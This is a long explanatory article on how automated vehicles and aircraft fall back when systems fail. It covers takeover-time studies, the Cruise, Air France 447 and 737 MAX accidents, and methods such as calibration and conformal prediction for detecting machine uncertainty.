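According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, requiring them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would stop the older regulation, R157, from applying to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

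### Keeping the ways out open

A driving system that has already determined it should stop needs only one plan, but a system still waiting for a diagnosis may need several, because the right fallback depends on what is wrong. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a robot can keep several plans available while it waits for a slow language model to respond. The method would also suit a human operator whose response time has a known upper limit.

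In the paper's main example, a delivery drone is about to land. A small, fast model compares what the drone observes with records of earlier, uneventful flights. If it finds nothing similar, it alerts a large language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, whether the drone should land in a parking lot or a field instead.

Meanwhile the flight computer plans a route to each alternative, keeping all the routes identical for as long as the language model might take to answer. The drone flies this shared part while it waits, so it can still reach every alternative when the answer comes. In practice, this usually makes the drone slow down. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen site without breaking its safety limits if a feasible plan exists at the start and the answer always arrives within the assumed time.

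In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone using this method reached the site the language model had chosen. A planner that kept alternatives available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that started to look for an alternative only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay on real hardware, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, far longer than the drone's four-second planning horizon. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 3.1 seconds but was less accurate. In a separate test with descriptions of anomalies, it recognised 82% of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm for 28% of the harmless ones, compared with 89% and 10% for GPT-4. The 100% success rate therefore means that the drone always reached the place the model chose,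 although that was not always the right place.

These models are now old, but the problem of the upper limit remains, because a proof that assumes a delay of at most 1.5 seconds does not hold if the network takes three. A longer limit also means losing more speed. If the car in the first example must be able to stop 150 metres ahead and wait ten seconds for an operator, it can brake steadily at 3 m/s² from the start. It then reaches the 150-metre point after ten seconds and has stopped by the time the answer arrives.

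Later work has widened the choice of fallbacks. In 2025, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues presented FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning during normal operation by identifying possible safe places to go and ways things might go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, it quickly plans a route that avoids the dangerous areas. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier methods for checking mainly whether the next manoeuvre is safe. Its framework also tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Without these checks, a vehicle could get stuck even if it avoided every collision.

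### Where there is nowhere to stop

An aircraft in flight can't pull over and stop as a car can. The F-16's backup controller steers the jet away from the ground, but someone still has to fly it home. In Colorado, Autoland needed 19 minutes to bring the King Air to a state in which it could wait safely. A fallback like this is nearly as complex as the normal flight, so it can't be the simple backup that the Simplex architecture is designed around.

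Aircraft equipment may also fail in ways that no written procedure covers. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites figures on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure. Pilots therefore had to improvise in about a quarter of all the incidents. The sample includes only successes, so it can't show how often pilots improvise and fail.

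Neogi and colleagues conclude that electric air taxis will continue to rely on people in unexpected situations for the foreseeable future. This is a problem for companies that want to fly them without a pilot, because an air taxi over a city has few places to land and cannot hover for long on its battery. Designers can reduce the number of emergencies that need a quick human response, but they cannot promise to eliminate them.

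### The Cruise crash

A car can nearly always stop, but stopping safely takes judgement. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, and it stopped with her trapped underneath.

The car then began to pull over to a safer place out of the traffic. Its software was programmed to do this after a side impact, and had wrongly classified the collision as one. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

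Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software did not track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to make them stay still after a similar collision.

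The car could have waited for a person where it was, but it moved to carry out its fallback, which was to pull over. A remote operator who had seen the camera image could have told it to stay put, but the software did not classify the situation as uncertain, so it did not wait for advice. Pulling over was safe only if the software was right about what had happened, and it is more likely than usual to be wrong after a collision.

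A simpler rule, to stop after any collision and not move again, would have spared the woman the second injury. UN Regulation 157 similarly gives a standstill as an example of the proper response to a collision. But a car that stays stopped can also do harm, like those that got in the way of fire engines during the San Francisco blackout. On a motorway, it may be hit from behind.

Whether to stop therefore depends on how the two risks compare. Suppose one in 10,000 stops in a motorway lane causes a serious crash, but only one in 50,000 of the doubts that prompt these stops turns out to be a real hazard of the same severity. A car that stops whenever it is in doubt will then cause five crashes for every one it prevents. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a complaint from SAE in April 2026 that the draft UN rules would require manufacturers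 to report a failure to reach the "mitigated risk condition", the drafts' name for the fallback state, but not a stop in an unsafe place. They also would not require manufacturers to report conflicts with other traffic during the fallback. If the final rules keep these gaps, regulators may count a stop that blocks an ambulance as a success.

### Slower, confined or withheld

On the strictest view, a system should never be in a situation where no operator can answer in time and it has no state in which it can safely wait. Bainbridge reached this conclusion about processes that could fail within seconds and had no reliable automatic response. Rueß and Burton list restricting what the AI does among the ways to make such a system safe. If a convincing safety argument is too costly or impossible, they suggest that engineers consider going back to conventional control.

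The mildest restriction is to go slower. The formula for the time budget also gives the highest speed at which an operator with a known response time *t* can still help. For a car that detects objects at distance *d* and brakes at *a*, this is

*v* = *a* (√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*).

With a detection distance of 150 metres and braking at 6 m/s², the results are:

| Operator's response time | Highest speed | Time to travel 50 km |
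|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 108 km/h | 28 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 79 km/h | 38 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 49 km/h | 62 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 26 km/h | 115 minutes |

Few people would accept a motorway journey at 26 km/h, and a car that slow would endanger the traffic behind it. But that speed is normal for a delivery robot on a private site, where the vehicle can wait for a person. The calculation also shows that better sensors can allow as much extra speed as faster operators can. If the car detects objects at 300 metres, an operator who takes ten seconds can still help at 89 km/h.

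Another restriction is to keep the system out of places it can't handle. UN Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its original version also limited the speed to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it has a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. Restrictions can also apply at certain times, as when Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service near its buses.

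Falling back to a safe state, or not operating, works only for dangers that somebody has already identified. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain that the car-safety standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to search for conditions that expose a system's weaknesses, then either change the design or restrict where the system operates. They argue that some of these conditions will inevitably remain undiscovered in a complex system, and that the standard gives no guidance on how few must remain before the system goes on the road. Manufacturers therefore have to decide how much unknown danger is acceptable.

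Withholding a system avoids its unknown dangers but also gives up its benefits. If Waymo's cars really have 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, taking them off the road because of a rare failure would probably lead to more injuries, because their passengers would travel in cars driven by people. Engineers would also lose the experience that reveals unknown conditions, although they can gather some of it with a safety driver on board or on a few well-understood routes.

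The harm done by withholding an automated system therefore depends on what people would use instead. Read strictly, the rule would ban Autoland, which has no safe state to wait in while it is flying, and passengers whose pilot is unconscious would have to land the aircraft themselves. If a robotaxi cannot cope with a flooded street, passengers can take a bus or ride with a human driver that evening, and the company loses some fares by keeping the robotaxi in the depot.

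## How quickly people respond when asked

An automated car has to perform the fallback itself only if the driver doesn't take over in time. How often that happens depends on how quickly drivers respond, and on whether better alerts and training can get them to respond within the time available. Researchers have studied this intensively since about 2010, mostly in driving simulators.

Experimenters usually measure takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines this as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It is shorter than the full response time because it excludes the rest of the manoeuvre. Experimenters also count the time available up to the moment the car would reach the obstacle. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects an object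 150 metres ahead, they count five seconds, but the time budget, which excludes the time needed for braking, is only 2.5 seconds. "Warning time" is a clearer name for the five-second figure.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared two warning times in *Take over!* (2013). In a moving simulator, 32 BMW employees worked on a visual search task while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident ahead. At that moment the car issued a takeover request, five seconds before impact for half the participants and seven seconds for the rest. They could brake or steer into the middle lane, which was otherwise free. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand, with no alert.

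Drivers who braked took an average of 2.1 seconds to do so with the shorter warning and 3.1 seconds with the longer one. Those who steered took 2.3 and 3.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues list average takeover times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, counting whichever action came first. Drivers given two extra seconds therefore acted about 0.8 seconds later, which left them about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

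The five-second warning left almost no margin for stopping. At 120 km/h and the earlier braking rate of 6 m/s², a driver has to start braking within 2.2 seconds to avoid the obstacle. The average driver who braked would just have stopped in time. A driver who braked after 2.4 seconds, one standard deviation later than average, would have hit the obstacle at about 30 km/h. The real margin is smaller, because Gold and colleagues counted a driver as braking once the pedal had moved a tenth of the way.

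The drivers also handled the car roughly. In the five-second group, acceleration in the manoeuvre averaged 6.8 m/s², compared with 2.9 for people who had been driving by hand. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most drivers in both groups did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

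Lack of time doesn't fully explain this. Drivers with the seven-second warning had about 4.1 seconds left when they acted, slightly more than the 3.8 seconds left to manual drivers who saw the accident from five seconds away. They still manoeuvred more violently, probably because they knew less about the traffic around them. The comparison is rough, because one group had 13 people and the other had no more than five.

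### Hands on the wheel

Some experiments time drivers only until they touch the wheel or press a button to resume manual driving. This is an incomplete measure of readiness. Liang and colleagues cite two studies, by Zeeb and colleagues and by Yoon and Ji, which found that the time people take to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations. The movement may be largely a reflex.

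Drivers take longer to begin a deliberate action in heavier traffic. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic, 3.3 in medium and 3.5 in dense traffic. Older drivers showed much the same pattern. The extra traffic gave drivers more to look at before they could choose what to do.

People can respond much faster when they don't have to work out what to do. In one experiment reviewed in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), participants who had to brake when they saw a prominent red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. Drivers can't respond that fast to an alert that signals them to take over without indicating what to do. If a car hands over control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel, the driver may not yet have seen the hazard.

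### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment in which the car counted down 60 seconds before it stopped driving.

In studies that directly compared longer and shorter warnings, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond to the longer ones. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. Slow responses to a long warning are therefore poor evidence of how fast the same driver could respond in an emergency.

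*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when asked, with no hazard ahead. The 26 drivers either watched the automation or read a newspaper before the request. At a simulated 70 mph, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what else the driver is doing.

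The slowest of these drivers might have reacted much sooner to a crashed car, but a request that doesn't feel urgent can still have a deadline. UN Regulation 157 lets a car begin stopping itself ten seconds after the request, and a driver who took 25 seconds would have exceeded that limit.

A warning can also come too early. Huang and Pitts, whose 2022 experiment Liang and colleagues review, caution that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. The studies in the review recommend from 5 to 15 seconds of warning. The recommendations differ partly because some are meant only to avoid collisions, while others are also meant to keep the driver comfortable. In one study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

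### The slowest drivers

The average takeover time is a poor measure of safety, because the drivers who crash are those who respond slowly. Response times are skewed, with many drivers near the average and a long tail of much slower ones. Eriksson and colleagues argue that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the population.

A rough calculation shows how large the tail can be. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers who were watching a video received a takeover request by light, sound and vibration together. They took 1.95 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.07. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, the shares of drivers still to respond would be:

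| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 23% |
| 4 seconds | 5% |
| 6 seconds | 0.7% |
| 8 seconds | 0.1% |

Drivers in this example take an average of 2 seconds to act. If the system allows them 2.5 seconds, almost a quarter act too late. It would have to allow about 5.6 seconds for 99% of them to act in time.

The slowest responses in real use are probably slower than the curve shows, because it describes people who were awake and taking part in an experiment. Zhang and colleagues note that real accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They also note that some participants never responded, and that the published averages leave those people out. They therefore decline to recommend a safe warning time from their data.

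### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road. If so, response times measured in simulators would be longer than in real driving.

Other features of the experiments make the measured times too short. Participants know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people respond about one second faster to their second takeover request than to their first. Gold and colleagues avoided this by testing each person once, but their participants had already experienced a takeover request in a practice drive and then waited only 15 minutes for the measured one. A car owner might drive for months before the first urgent request.

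Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues use these data to calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the experiments. The drivers were presumably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly someone watching a film would respond. Even test drivers look away, as one did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

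Simulators are more reliable for comparisons than for exact response times. If sound works better than a light alone in a simulator, it probably also does on the road, even if the response times differ.

### Air France 447

Airline pilots are better trained than motorists and often have more time, but they can take control immediately and still not understand the situation. The BEA's second-by-second reconstruction from the flight recorders shows that this happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

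When the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 am, at 35,000 feet, the handover succeeded by the standards of the car experiments. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said at once that he had the controls, and 11 seconds after the disconnection his colleague said that they had lost the speed readings.

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and slowed down. His colleague read out the failure messages in a disorganised way. He noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, and the flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. It means the wings are close to losing lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose, but the flying pilot kept raising it.

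The original fault had almost cleared by then. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed about a minute after the disconnection. The instruments were now working, but the aircraft was stalling because of the crew's actions.

The captain came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, the speed readings became invalid again and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning stayed silent while the flying pilot did the wrong thing. When he later pushed the nose down, which was correct, the speed readings returned and the warning sounded again. The recording ends 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

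The BEA lists a simulator exercise on loss of airspeed readings for all three pilots in the 2008–2009 season. The co-pilot who was flying attended that training in February 2009, four months before the accident. Only the captain's record includes a session that combined the exercise with flight at 35,000 feet, in 1997.

The NTSB cites the BEA's conclusion that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked speed probes from the succession of failure messages. The BEA recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such faults. The accident shows that extra minutes help little when people's understanding of the problem is not improving. The useful time may therefore be much shorter than the time before impact, and in this case it was less than a minute. An accident report can't show how often other crews handled the same fault safely.

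### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots acting immediately if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), the US House Transportation Committee put the assumed response time at about four seconds.

This assumption affected the design. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. If Boeing had allowed for a slower response, it might have rated the hazard as more serious and needed to provide stronger protection.

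On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain began to trim the other way, but he only partly reversed the movement. His first correction with the trim switches therefore came about 12 seconds after MCAS began moving the stabiliser, though he may have been pulling on the control column before that.

Even the crew who landed safely, on the Lion Air flight before the accident, did not behave as Boeing had assumed. The captain cut out the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it out again. The crew also went through three checklists. Switching the trim back on confirmed the cause but took time that the assessment had not allowed for. According to the NTSB, the responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions.

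The FAA then tried better instructions. In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered an expanded procedure that described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to leave the electric trim cut out for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the instructions may have helped the Ethiopian crew find the right switches, which they apparently used, but too late. Recorder data indicate that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact, contrary to the procedure, and MCAS soon pushed the nose down one last time.

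A joint study by the FAA and industry warned in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error in new designs were not "very satisfactory". In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods, and that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately to a fault consider every alert that might accompany it.

### Surprise, vigilance and practice

Surprised people have to give up one explanation of what is happening before they can find another. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers who could anticipate a takeover request, for example from the weather or a regular schedule, responded about 0.5 seconds sooner. Several alarms at once make it harder to find an explanation. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, so that the pilot responds late or deals with the wrong problem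 first. The NTSB does not give the length of the delay in seconds.

Bainbridge thought that vigilance, the ability to keep watching when little happens, lasted about half an hour. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue, which monotony alone can cause, from drowsiness, the urge to sleep. Either can leave a driver with too little attention to make sense of the road. Drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.2 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers with no other task. But closing the eyes only mildly imitates sleep, and most experiments are too short to test what happens after hours of uneventful driving.

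Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that separates the effects of different conditions. In a typical urgent case, it predicts a response time of 1.62 seconds for drivers who are supposed to supervise the automation and 2.15 seconds for those who are allowed to look away. Supervision therefore seems to save about half a second, if the driver is actually supervising.

Practice matters because taking over requires skills that people don't use while the automation is running. The co-pilot who was flying Air France 447 had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and long-haul crews normally leave the cruise to the autopilot. His colleague had flown the outward leg to Rio to get the recent experience he needed to stay qualified. The job gave the pilots little practice at flying by hand, but these records don't measure how much skill they had lost.

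The clearest measured effect of practice is that drivers respond one second faster to their second takeover request than to their first. Part of this improvement may be reduced surprise, since a driver who has just had one request expects another. The repetition also took place within an experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the benefit would remain after several months.

### How much the remedies can save

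The comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis indicate which changes shorten a driver's response and by how much:

| Change | Average saving | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.4 seconds | 5 or fewer |
| No device in the driver's hands | 1.3 seconds | 6 or more |
| Awake and alert instead of eyes closed | 1.2 seconds | 5 or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.0 second | 6 or more |
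| A takeover request instead of none | 0.6 seconds | 6 or more |
| A request the driver can anticipate | 0.5 seconds | 5 or fewer |
| No visual task, with hands free in both cases | 0.3 seconds | 6 or more |

These savings overlap. They add up to more than six seconds, over twice the average takeover time, so no driver could gain them all. Many are also already in use. A car that already sounds an alarm, for example, cannot save another 1.4 seconds by adding one. Yoon and colleagues found a smaller benefit, with drivers responding 0.3 to 0.5 seconds faster to light, sound and vibration together than to a visual signal alone. In the meta-analysis, alerts that point towards the hazard did not shorten the average response, though they might still help drivers choose a better manoeuvre.

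The statistical model gives a more realistic estimate of how much response times could still fall. Its typical driver, who hears an alarm while looking at a fixed screen, responds in 2.15 seconds. Adding vibration cuts this to 1.80 seconds, and removing the visual task as well cuts it to about 1.6, a total reduction of roughly a quarter.

If every driver in the earlier log-normal example responded a quarter faster, the share too late for a 2.5-second budget would fall from 23% to about 10%. That would prevent many crashes, but 10% is still far from a safety limit. For 99% of drivers to act in time, every response would have to be more than twice as fast, and nothing in these studies comes close to that. A budget of less than a second is too short even for the average person braking at a stop sign.

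The same remedies help more when drivers have four seconds to respond. Responding a quarter faster then cuts the share of drivers who are too late from 5% to just over 1%. A loud alarm, regular practice and rules against holding a phone are therefore most valuable where an alert driver already nearly always has enough time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should give drivers more time rather than try to make them faster, for example by using longer-range sensors. The car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to detect the object about 244 metres away, not 150, to leave 5.6 seconds for the driver and 2.5 for braking. It would need somewhat more distance than that, because drivers use part of any extra time before they act.

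Liang and colleagues propose that cars set the warning time for each handover. The car would use cameras, pedal sensors and the traffic outside to predict how long the driver will take to respond, then add a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the studies they compare, the recommended warning times leave an average buffer of six seconds after a takeover of about 2.7 seconds. Their method suits a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, where the car can choose when to ask, but it can't help with an object that first appears five seconds ahead. Even if the car correctly predicts that the driver needs nine seconds, it can't provide that much time unless it slows down first.

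When people have several minutes to respond, reacting faster makes almost no difference. The crew of Air France 447 took control immediately, and a louder alarm would have given them one more thing to interpret. The NTSB wants displays that show pilots which action has the highest priority when many alerts sound together, but it did not measure how much time these would save. Inagaki's tests of "Go" and "Abort" messages suggest that such displays would help but not solve the problem.

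## Whether the machine can judge well enough on its own

When nobody can answer within two or three seconds, the machine has to decide by itself. That is safe only if it can detect in time that its reading of the situation is doubtful, and if it then acts better than a hurried or absent person would. Engineers have several methods for detecting doubt, which work well in familiar conditions but much less reliably when conditions change.

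### Confidence and how often it is right

An image-recognition model attaches a confidence to each answer, such as 95% for "cardboard box". To measure calibration, engineers group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. Here is an invented set of 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 5 points |
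| 55% | 100 | 65 (65%) | 10 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 percentage points, which researchers call the expected calibration error. It does not show the direction of each gap, and this model is overconfident in the first two rows but too cautious in the third. The first row is the most dangerous because a system is most likely to act on those answers without asking anyone. The system's designer would expect 30 mistakes among the 600 answers and get 60.

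A well-calibrated model can still be useless for deciding when to ask a human. The model in the table is right 815 times out of 1,000. If it gave a confidence of 81.5% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which cases to refer.

Unfamiliar inputs are a common cause of overconfidence. *Uncertainties we can rely on*, an article by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a model trained only on dogs and domestic cats. The model may label a jaguar a domestic cat with very high confidence, because a jaguar looks much more like a cat than a dog.

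*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones. On ordinary photographs, the recent models were more accurate but tended to report less confidence than their accuracy justified. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8 points.

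A simple correction called temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, chosen using examples with known answers. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6 points. But when Hekler and colleagues degraded the photographs with effects such as blur and noise, confidence rose relative to accuracy. This brought the underconfident models closer to good calibration, but the corrected ones had no underconfidence left to offset the rise. For a model called EVA, the correction made calibration worse at the two highest of five degradation levels, by 3.4 points at the highest. The recent models' good results under degraded conditions therefore come partly from two errors that cancel out, and a designer can't rely on that happening on a new road.

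A car's surroundings change from light to dark every evening. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection scores fell by as much as 62.9% at night. The test is deliberately harsh, since a manufacturer would also train on night images. The test images also come from a different collection, so weather and light may not explain the whole drop. The results still show that a detector can do much worse in conditions missing from its training.

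Calibration also doesn't measure the worst failure, when a detector misses a pedestrian altogether, because it compares confidence with accuracy only for the objects the detector reports.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch inputs unlike the training examples. Some methods measure how far a new input lies from those examples, as the small model on Sinha and colleagues' delivery drone did, and others look for unusual patterns in the model's output. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists debris, animals and unfamiliar vehicle types as things a car needs to recognise as new.

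A detector can mislabel an unknown object as a familiar one or miss it entirely. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the usual benchmarks mainly measure how well a method flags wrong labels and do not penalise it for unknown objects it misses. A method can therefore score well even if it fails to detect a hazard such as a mattress on the motorway.

Unfamiliar objects are also rare, so most alarms can be false even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose that one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 1% of familiar ones. Among a million objects, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 9,999, so only about one alarm in 106 is genuine. If the car braked hard at each alarm, it would itself be a hazard, and if it asked an operator each time, the operator would soon stop taking the requests seriously. Raising the detector's threshold reduces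 false alarms but makes it miss more unfamiliar objects.

### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the set contains the right answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, and the method works with any trained model.

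The model is first run on, say, 99 labelled images that were not used in training, and its confidence in the correct answer for each is ranked from highest to lowest. If the 90th value is 15%, the set for a new image includes every answer with a confidence of at least 15%. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the confidence in its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer.

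If the model gives 55% to "cardboard box", 35% to "concrete block" and 5% to "plastic bag", the set contains the box and the block. The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. The set can also make it unnecessary to ask a human. If the car should brake for both objects, it can do so without identifying which one is there.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common". In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained models to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee held for new images from those clinics but failed for images from two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the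 new clinics restored the guarantee. Such recalibration is practical for a hospital but not for a car that has just driven into fog.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. In a second test, on skin lesions, the overall rate was correct, but the sets included the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. The guarantee also does not apply separately to cases where the set contains a single answer, which are the ones a machine would naturally act on alone. Mehrtens and colleagues show that, with two possible answers, a method could reach 90% coverage by giving both answers 90% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 10%. A machine that acted only on single answers would then be wrong every time it acted.

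The size of the loss is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested eight supply-chain prediction tasks across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The target was 90% coverage for every method, and coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in the least affected task and 77.1 in the most affected. Standard tests for changed data raised an alarm for all eight tasks, so the alarms did not distinguish the smallest loss from the largest. In the worst tasks, the models grew more confident as they became less accurate. The same difficulty would arise with a monitor on a vehicle, although driving is very different from ordering goods.

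Some methods restore part of the lost coverage by enlarging the sets. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) did this on standard image collections in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Larger sets contain the true answer more often but are less informative. In a fleet of vehicles, they would also lead to more questions for the operators, and a snowstorm would enlarge the sets for every vehicle at once.

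### The Fraunhofer uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Kaiserslautern use an "uncertainty wrapper" to estimate a model's uncertainty without changing the model or looking inside it. A decision tree groups situations by factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. For each group, the wrapper counts the model's past errors and calculates an upper limit on its error rate. A separate check is meant to detect when the model is outside its intended area of use, for example because a car built for German roads has left Germany.

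*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests this on German traffic signs, using up to ten successive images as a car approached each sign. The recognition model got 7.89% of single images wrong. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. For about two-thirds of the cases, the wrapper estimated with 99.9% confidence that the chance of error was at most 0.72%.

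Errors in images of the same sign are not independent, because a dirty lens can spoil every image. If three images each have an 8% chance of error, multiplying the chances gives about 0.05%, but Groß and colleagues found that this method made the estimates badly overconfident. Their wrapper instead measures how often the combined answer is wrong. Collecting ten images also leaves less time to act.

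Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of data. With no errors among *n* examples, the upper limit on the error rate at 99.9% confidence is roughly 6.9/*n*. A limit of 0.72% needs about 960 faultless examples of similar situations, and a limit of one in a million needs 6.9 million. The traffic-sign test also left out the check on whether the system was within its area of use, because all the test images came from inside that area. Most of the bad weather in the images was artificial.

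A machine that detects its own uncertainty can sometimes act more cautiously instead of asking a human or stopping. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) consider a lorry following another, where the safe gap depends on how hard the leader can brake. If the estimate of the leader's grip on the road is too uncertain, the follower assumes the worst possible value and keeps a longer gap. In their simulation, always assuming the worst required an average gap of 14.7 metres. The best of their methods, which adds a safety margin based on the uncertainty, reduced this to 10.4 metres. The reduction depends on the probabilities they assumed.

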